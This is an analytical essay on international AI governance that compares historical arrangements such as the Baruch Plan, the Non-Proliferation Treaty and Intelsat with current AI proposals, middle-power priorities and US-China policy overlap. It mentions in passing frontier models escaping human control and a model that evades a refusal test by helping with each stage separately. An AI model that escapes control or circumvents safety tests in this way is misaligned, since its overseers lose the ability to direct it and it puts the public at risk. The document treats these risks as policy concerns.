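Some national narratives are older and more deeply rooted than the wording of any one plan. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, published in the MIT Science Policy Review, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the EU. They define a national narrative as a collective story, rooted in history, about who a people are and what part their government should play in technology. They argue that these stories shape what each power counts as a benefit or harm of AI, and that the resulting policy differences cause tension between pairs of powers and obstruct wider cooperation.

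If Yang and colleagues are right, editing a plan would achieve little, because officials in Beijing and Washington would read the same sentence differently. Ideally, they would like policymakers to learn to understand each other's narratives, but as a more practical step they recommend cooperation in narrow technical areas where each side needs something from the other. One example is the proposal that the United States and China define an AI incident by its visible effects, since neither side would have to accept the other's view of the technology.

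Recent events suggest that narratives explain only part of policy. The American position on AI at the UN reversed between 2024 and 2025, when the government changed. The country's national story cannot have changed that much in 18 months. China and the United States also describe the world very differently, but China's export rules for rare earths took much the same form as American rules for chips, because each country had similar power over a supply chain.

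### From publics to governments

The experiments measure what people say minutes after reading one short text. In a real debate over a treaty, voters would hear both supporters and opponents for months, and much of the effect of any one message might wear off. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing to cooperate "even if" their country loses an advantage, and they might answer differently after a data centre had closed in their town.

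Public opinion also has limited influence over AI policy. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that the American approach fitted public preferences worst, including those of Americans. Americans wanted safety first and public oversight, while their government emphasised innovation and left more to the market. In China, the approval that matters comes from party leaders, and researchers cannot randomly assign them to read different articles. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between richer, better-educated people in professional jobs and everyone else in their views on national and international governance, but this may not hold for cabinet ministers, who have access to secret intelligence.

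The available evidence on governments comes mostly from history and official statements, where it is hard to separate the effect of a plan's wording from the effect of what it proposes. For example, the Chinese complaint that Amodei's 2026 plan was a "Cold War playbook" could be about its language or its substance, since the plan would have kept advanced chips from China however it was worded.

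## Which terms made plans acceptable to other states

States' decisions to join a plan are explained less by its wording than by what they would lose by joining or staying out. States have accepted plans that openly served one country and refused plans presented as serving all humanity.

### The plans side by side

No government has adopted the last four plans in the table, so for these the final column names those whom the plan would restrain.

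| Plan | Whose interest it cites | Who controls it | Who gains | Who accepted it | Whom it restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All peoples | An international authority, with no veto on punishments | Everyone in the end, with American bombs kept during the transition | Ten of the twelve states on the UN commission, but not the Soviet Union | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | All humanity | All parties, but any recognised nuclear state can block amendments | States with safer neighbours, and the five that kept their bombs | 191 parties, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | States without weapons strictly, the five loosely |
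| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States, and users worldwide | Comsat, with 61 per cent of the votes | The United States first, then its partners | American allies with few alternatives | All members, which committed to a single system |
| Intelsat, 1973 | Users in all countries | A board with votes by use, capped at 40 per cent | All users | About 80 states, later more than 140 | The United States most |
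| American AI plan and chip controls, 2025–26 | The United States | The US government | American companies and their customers | Other states had no vote | Foreign buyers and American sellers |
| WAICO, 2026 | All humanity, especially developing countries | Unknown, because the voting rules are not public | Members that receive training, and China | 38 founding members | Nobody so far |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All humanity | The General Assembly | All states | Nearly all, though the United States later voted against the panel's members | Nobody |
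| US–China talks, 2026 | Each country, and both together | The two governments | Both, and others if a warning prevents a war | Both | Nobody, under any published duty |
| Coalition of democracies, 2024–26 | Democracies, and everyone | The United States and its allies | Members first, then supporters | China and President Trump rejected the 2026 version | China, and in some versions the members |
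| Plan A, 2026 | Everyone | The United States and China | Those two first, others by an unstated share | No government | All frontier developers |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Everyone | The United States and China, each with a veto | Everyone, if the danger is real | No government | Everyone |
| ASI Prevention proposal | Middle powers, and everyone | Its members | Everyone, if the danger is real | No government | Members directly, superpowers through trade |

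The interest a plan cites is a poor guide to which states accepted it. The Baruch Plan and the UN panel were both presented as serving humanity, but each failed to win the support of a superpower. Intelsat began as a project for American prestige, and most of the world's states eventually became members.

Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat in its later form combined wide membership with limits that actually constrained their members. In both cases the leading states needed other states to join. The superpowers could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons if other states kept building them, and a telephone network with few members would have been of little use. In return, the other states got something they could not easily get outside, such as inspections of a neighbour or a cheap satellite link.

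If even one plan was widely accepted without a given condition, that condition is not necessary for acceptance. But a dozen plans, chosen because they are prominent, cannot prove a general rule about what makes plans acceptable.

### Where one state's effort is enough

In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett names three factors that determine whether the world gets a global public good: the nature of the good, the differences between the countries that want it, and the design of the institution that supplies it. Because no world government can make states pay, an arrangement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

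One party's self-interest can be enough to provide a best-shot good, such as defence against asteroids. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in the same class, as long as a race does not divert effort from it.

Governments, however, will fund research that meets their own needs. Barrett points out that researchers developed effective vaccines for diseases that threaten every country, but not for those that threaten only the poorest. Safety research could have similar gaps. An American laboratory that checks whether its model refuses dangerous requests in English has less reason to check in Hausa, and a Nigerian hospital using the model would bear the risk.

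Some results are also easier to share than others. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that developers can separate from work on capabilities: tools that detect harmful output, test protocols, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. A government can publish these with little fear of strengthening a rival. For alignment research and other work that also makes models more capable, they suggest sharing results through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of them. For instance, a laboratory might tell foreign developers that a common safeguard fails and how to repair it, without revealing how it found the flaw.

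Weakest-link goods require every state to contribute. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods notes that the eradication of smallpox may have depended on a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to bring about. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, concludes that every state has a selfish reason to help others become stable and competent. Rich countries would have the same reason to pay for inspectors in a country that hosts large data centres but has few people who understand them.

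Barrett distinguishes weakest-link goods from mutual restraint, and the distinction matters for AI. A government in a civil war cannot vaccinate its villages even if it wants to, so money and training help with weakest-link goods. Mutual restraint calls for treaties and norms, because a government that tests a nuclear bomb could easily have refrained. Norms can be powerful even without enforcement. AI Impacts cites the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate with their own.

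Preventing loss of control requires both expertise and restraint. A small state that cannot tell what a foreign company is running in its data centres needs expertise. The United States and China already have plenty of expertise, but they would have to show restraint. Today the outcome depends mostly on whether a few governments do so, because few countries can train frontier models. If training becomes much cheaper, more states will need to show restraint, and more will need help.

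Safety research by one country cannot replace restraint by the others. The possible exception is a laboratory publishing a safe method that is also cheaper and more capable than the unsafe ones, because developers everywhere would then have their own reasons to adopt it. A government writing a national plan cannot count on such a method being found.

### Limits on the author and the order of steps

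The evidence is mixed on whether a plan must bind whoever wrote it before other states will accept it. Intelsat's membership grew after the United States agreed in the 1973 treaty to a cap on its votes, although the network's growing usefulness also attracted members. But almost every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though five kept their nuclear weapons. Many of those that joined valued a neighbour's promise not to build nuclear weapons more than equal treatment by the great powers.

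If a plan limits the state that proposed it, that limit also has to hold when complying hurts that state. Germany had pressed for the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, which restricts government borrowing in countries that share the euro. In November 2003, after Germany and France had both broken the limits, EU finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to penalties. Barrett cites the pact as a case in which the threat of punishment turned out not to be credible. An American limit on training runs would have the same weakness if no other party could do anything when an American company exceeded it.

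The order of steps mattered most in 1946, when Washington and Moscow each proposed a sequence that left the other exposed, and neither accepted. Intelsat's partners accepted an order that favoured the United States, giving Comsat control at once in return for talks five years later. If those talks had failed, the partners would have lost money and influence but not their safety.

Suppose Arland gains 10 if an agreement succeeds and loses *L* if it collapses after Arland has carried out its part. If the chance of collapse is *r*, Arland should accept only if (1 − *r*) × 10 is greater than *rL*. The chance of collapse must therefore be below two-thirds if *L* is 5, and below about 9 per cent if *L* is 100.

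Suppose the two sides now move in ten small steps, so that neither is ever more than one step ahead and Arland loses at most 10 in a collapse. Arland can then accept a chance of collapse of up to one half. Governments could exchange visits to data centres this way, one for one, and stop if the other side stopped. They could not do the same with research or model weights, because a state that has handed them over cannot take them back. Plan A would have companies publish their methods, so it exposes the leader to a risk that small steps do not remove.

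### Checks that members can use and gains they can keep

States have more reason to accept a limit if they can check for themselves whether others are keeping it, as Argentina and Brazil could through their joint nuclear agency. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the testing country. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

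The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither can check the other's command systems. Both probably intended to keep that control anyway. States seem willing to accept an agreement without verification when it requires them to give up little, or when cheating by the other side would do them little harm. A cap on frontier training would require them to give up something significant, and cheating could do them significant harm.

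Most countries could not inspect an advanced model even if they had access to it. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that because nobody can fully explain how such models reach their outputs, trust shifts to certificates, audits and disclosure rules, and states that run credible audits gain influence. Her main example is Singapore, which has published and repeatedly updated a framework for governing AI. A state like Singapore might one day check American and Chinese developers for countries that trust neither government, but its current framework guides companies on responsible use and does not provide for inspections of frontier training.

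South Korea's experience shows why lasting benefits matter. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and its two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have factories there that need American equipment. After the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let the factories keep receiving the equipment. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran says South Korea responded with more diplomacy and heavier investment at home, including a planned national fund of 100 trillion won, part of which would support Korean AI models. The fund would have been economically attractive anyway, so the threat to the waivers can only partly explain it.

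South Korea had nevertheless accepted the waivers, and 38 states founded WAICO without any published guarantee that China would maintain the services it offers. Governments accept benefits that others can withdraw if they would otherwise have none. But they also look for substitutes, which weakens the arrangement over time. A state that wants partners to stay in its plan has a reason to give them something they own, as Intelsat's members owned their ground stations.

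### Votes, revision and exit

Countries tend to demand a larger share in decisions when they pay more. Barrett uses UN peacekeeping as an example. The permanent members of the Security Council have the most say over which operations go ahead and also pay most of the cost. When other countries pay more, they press harder for a change in the voting rules or the membership. Asking India to give up large training runs under an AI agreement would create similar pressure, because the growth India gave up would also be a contribution.

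Intelsat's partners used the promised conference to obtain an assembly and a smaller American share, which supports the value of votes. The UN panel shows a drawback, since a body in which every state has one vote pleased most governments but repelled the country with the strongest AI companies. Giving other states a share reduces the leading state's control, so votes may drive away the few states whose restraint matters most, even if they attract many others.

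A formal vote can also give a state less influence than it seems to. Heather Baser, writing for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods in 2006, found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to carry out the results. A ministry with two AI specialists can vote on a technical standard but will struggle to draft one. WAICO's training places could reduce that problem, though officials trained by one country may come to share its view of what the standard should be.

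Rules for revision made unequal terms easier to accept in two cases. Intelsat's first agreement set a date for new talks, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the treaty's parties extended it indefinitely and so lost the protection of a time limit, yet hardly any of them left. By then they had built their security around the treaty, and the nuclear states had less to fear from complaints.

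The right to leave is more dangerous for AI than it was for satellites. A country that left Intelsat took only its traffic with it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear skills it had built up as a member, and a state that left an AI agreement could take copies of everything it had learned. One answer is to make the agreement easy to revise but slow to leave. For example, the parties could adjust the limits every year, while a state that wanted to leave would first have to return or lock shared systems under inspection.

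None of the six conditions was necessary in every case, but they seem to matter more as the stakes rise. States accepted an unequal satellite company because they could tolerate a bad outcome, and they will be more careful with a technology that might determine their security.

### What middle powers ask for

Official documents from regional bodies offer some evidence of what governments outside the two leading AI powers want. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 of them, published between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the G20 group of large economies. A language model did the first sorting, and the researchers then checked quotations by hand.

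All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including education and skills, work, the digital economy, climate policy and gender equality. Loss of control is not one of the ten. They also attach training and infrastructure to their rules because many members could not comply without that support. ASEAN deals with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that none of them dominates. The African Union wants to help design global rules instead of receiving them.

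Turobov and colleagues conclude that most of the world is rejecting a choice between the superpowers. Their evidence does not fully support this, because some of it comes from APEC and the G20, and both superpowers belong to both groups. The 62 per cent of world output they attribute to this majority is APEC's share, which includes the American and Chinese economies. Statements that need every member's agreement also leave out whatever members disagree about. The documents from ASEAN and the African Union are better evidence, since neither superpower is a member.

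Tran's case studies suggest a similar wish to keep options open. South Korea delays commitments it could not reverse. Singapore works with different partners on different subjects. India tries to change what the talks are about, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion. Tran doesn't claim that these governments follow a deliberate strategy. All three countries are technologically strong, so the findings can't be assumed to apply to countries such as Kenya or Peru.

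If this picture is right, a plan that demands exclusive loyalty would require middle powers to give up what they most want to keep, their freedom to deal with rival powers. This is a problem for the American offer of complete technology packages, for any coalition that expects its supporters to shun China, and for the ASI Prevention proposal, whose members would have to restrict trade in AI with both superpowers at once. A treaty on loss of control would probably attract more of these governments if it also offered things they already want, such as training and access to computing power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly combined a ban on nuclear weapons with help with civilian nuclear energy.

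### Where American and Chinese documents already overlap

The two leading powers have more in common on paper than their speeches suggest. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents that they had collected in April 2024, including laws, standards and company papers. They left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. For each topic they judged whether the overlap was strong, moderate or weak:

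- Strong: telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, experts and officials together.
- Moderate: bias, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing models, outside audits, and licensing or registration.
- Weak: privacy, risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, and liability.

Agreement is strongest on aims that few people oppose and weaker on several measures that would expose companies to demands or penalties. Countries can also use the same term but mean different things. Both countries' documents mention chemical dangers, but a Chinese test of AI models grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. The American documents focused on how much a model would add to an attacker's ability to build a weapon. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing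 a direct question and still fail the American one by helping with each stage of the work separately. Loss of human control appeared in some Chinese documents but much more often in American ones.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing for dangerous capabilities and on keeping advanced models away from non-state groups. Documents on both sides call for protecting model weights from theft, which would help keep the models from those groups. The overlap is partial because each government also wants to protect its companies' models from the other's spies.

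Two researchers sorted the overlaps and settled disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how consistent their coding was. Much of the American material is also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The findings therefore indicate what the two bureaucracies could once discuss, but the 2026 talks are better evidence of what they will discuss now. Bessent's agenda for those talks included testing models before release, one of the topics with moderate overlap.

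In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding examined 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and named farming, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity as fields where countries could work together with few security concerns. Cybersecurity fits that description poorly, since one country can exploit a flaw that another reports for repair. Cooperation on the other four is easier because it doesn't affect the balance of power between rivals, but for the same reason it would do little to restrain frontier AI.

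### Wide acceptance and weak restraint

A plan can attract participants by asking very little of them. Of the eight arrangements in the table that governments have proposed or adopted, WAICO, the UN bodies and the US–China talks all found willing participants, but none has yet restrained a frontier developer. Papers from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describe the same problem in climate policy. According to Barrett, negotiators had to weaken the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to persuade countries to take part, and it still gave them almost no reason to comply.

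For a weakest-link good or mutual restraint, the number of signatures is a poor measure of success. Suppose five states can train a dangerous model. A treaty among those five would contain the danger, at least until a sixth state acquired the ability, while a treaty with 150 members that included only three of them would leave the other two free to train the model. Wide membership has other uses, such as making it harder for developers to move abroad, but it cannot make up for the absence of a state that can train the model. Blomquist and colleagues add that treating safety as everyone's duty can obscure the responsibility of the few who build the systems.

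The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, largely avoided this trade-off. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so staying out became more expensive as membership grew. It also began with modest cuts, which the parties later expanded into a phase-out. Kyoto, as Anomaly explains, set limits for only 38 rich countries, and everyone else could benefit without acting. He objects that Barrett's comparison of the two treaties is incomplete, because companies had cheap substitutes for the chemicals but not for fossil fuels. Kyoto might therefore have failed even with better terms.

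Whether trade limits persuade a state to join depends on what it would give up by joining. Suppose Arland would lose 6 by complying, and loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. Arland gains from joining once there are more than 12 members. If it would lose 100 by complying, because it expects superintelligence to bring enormous power, the plan would need more than 200 members, and there are fewer states than that in the world. Pressure on a superpower would therefore have to come from the few countries that hold something it cannot replace, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines.

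In this respect frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels than the ozone chemicals. Governments expect it to bring growth and military power, and they have no equally attractive substitute. Narrow systems for medicine or transport could supply some of the growth, so governments would give up less by restraining frontier AI. They would give up even less if there were evidence that a particular kind of model was likely to escape control, since nobody gains from owning a system they cannot direct.

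### Plans that states have good reason to accept

Trade pressure can lead more states to join a plan, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence that a state accepts the plan. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane addressed this problem in 2006 by proposing a standard for judging global institutions. They called an institution legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it has the right to make rules, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. States have good reason to follow the rules of a normatively legitimate institution even when a particular rule does not suit them.

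They did not think that consent by states could settle the matter. Weak states may agree because they have no real alternative, and undemocratic governments may not speak for their people. Their own standard asks for the continuing consent of democratic states and for three further qualities:

- The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that states could not get from a feasible alternative.
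- Its conduct does not depart badly from its own procedures and stated goals.

An institution must also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge and challenge it, and be open to revising its goals in response. This standard is deliberately modest and doesn't require an institution to be fair in every respect, because almost no existing institution would meet a demand for full justice.

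The Non-Proliferation Treaty does well on benefits, because no available alternative has done as much to keep inspectors in so many countries. It does worse on integrity, because the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament but have removed specific commitments from recent drafts. WAICO's founding agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet properly judge it by the same standard. American chip controls may give other countries some protection from dangerous AI, but democracies such as Brazil never consented to them and have no formal way to challenge them.

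The MIRI draft treaty is a harder case. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its drafters believe, a halt would benefit every country more than any rule in the table. But the United States and China would run it, and the text does not promise other members the information they would need to challenge a decision. Its defenders could argue that the two governments would never accept a wider council, so a two-member council might be the best feasible version. They would have to show evidence for this, because other states could not otherwise tell whether the inequality was unavoidable or just suited the two governments.

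The standard also gives special weight to democratic consent, which creates a practical difficulty for AI. On this view, China's consent would add little to an agreement's legitimacy, but no agreement could contain frontier AI without it. Washington and Beijing could thus prevent a disaster through an agreement that most of the people affected had no part in approving. Publishing inspection results to all members and setting a date for admitting others to the council would reduce this gap in legitimacy without giving either power more reason to fear the other.
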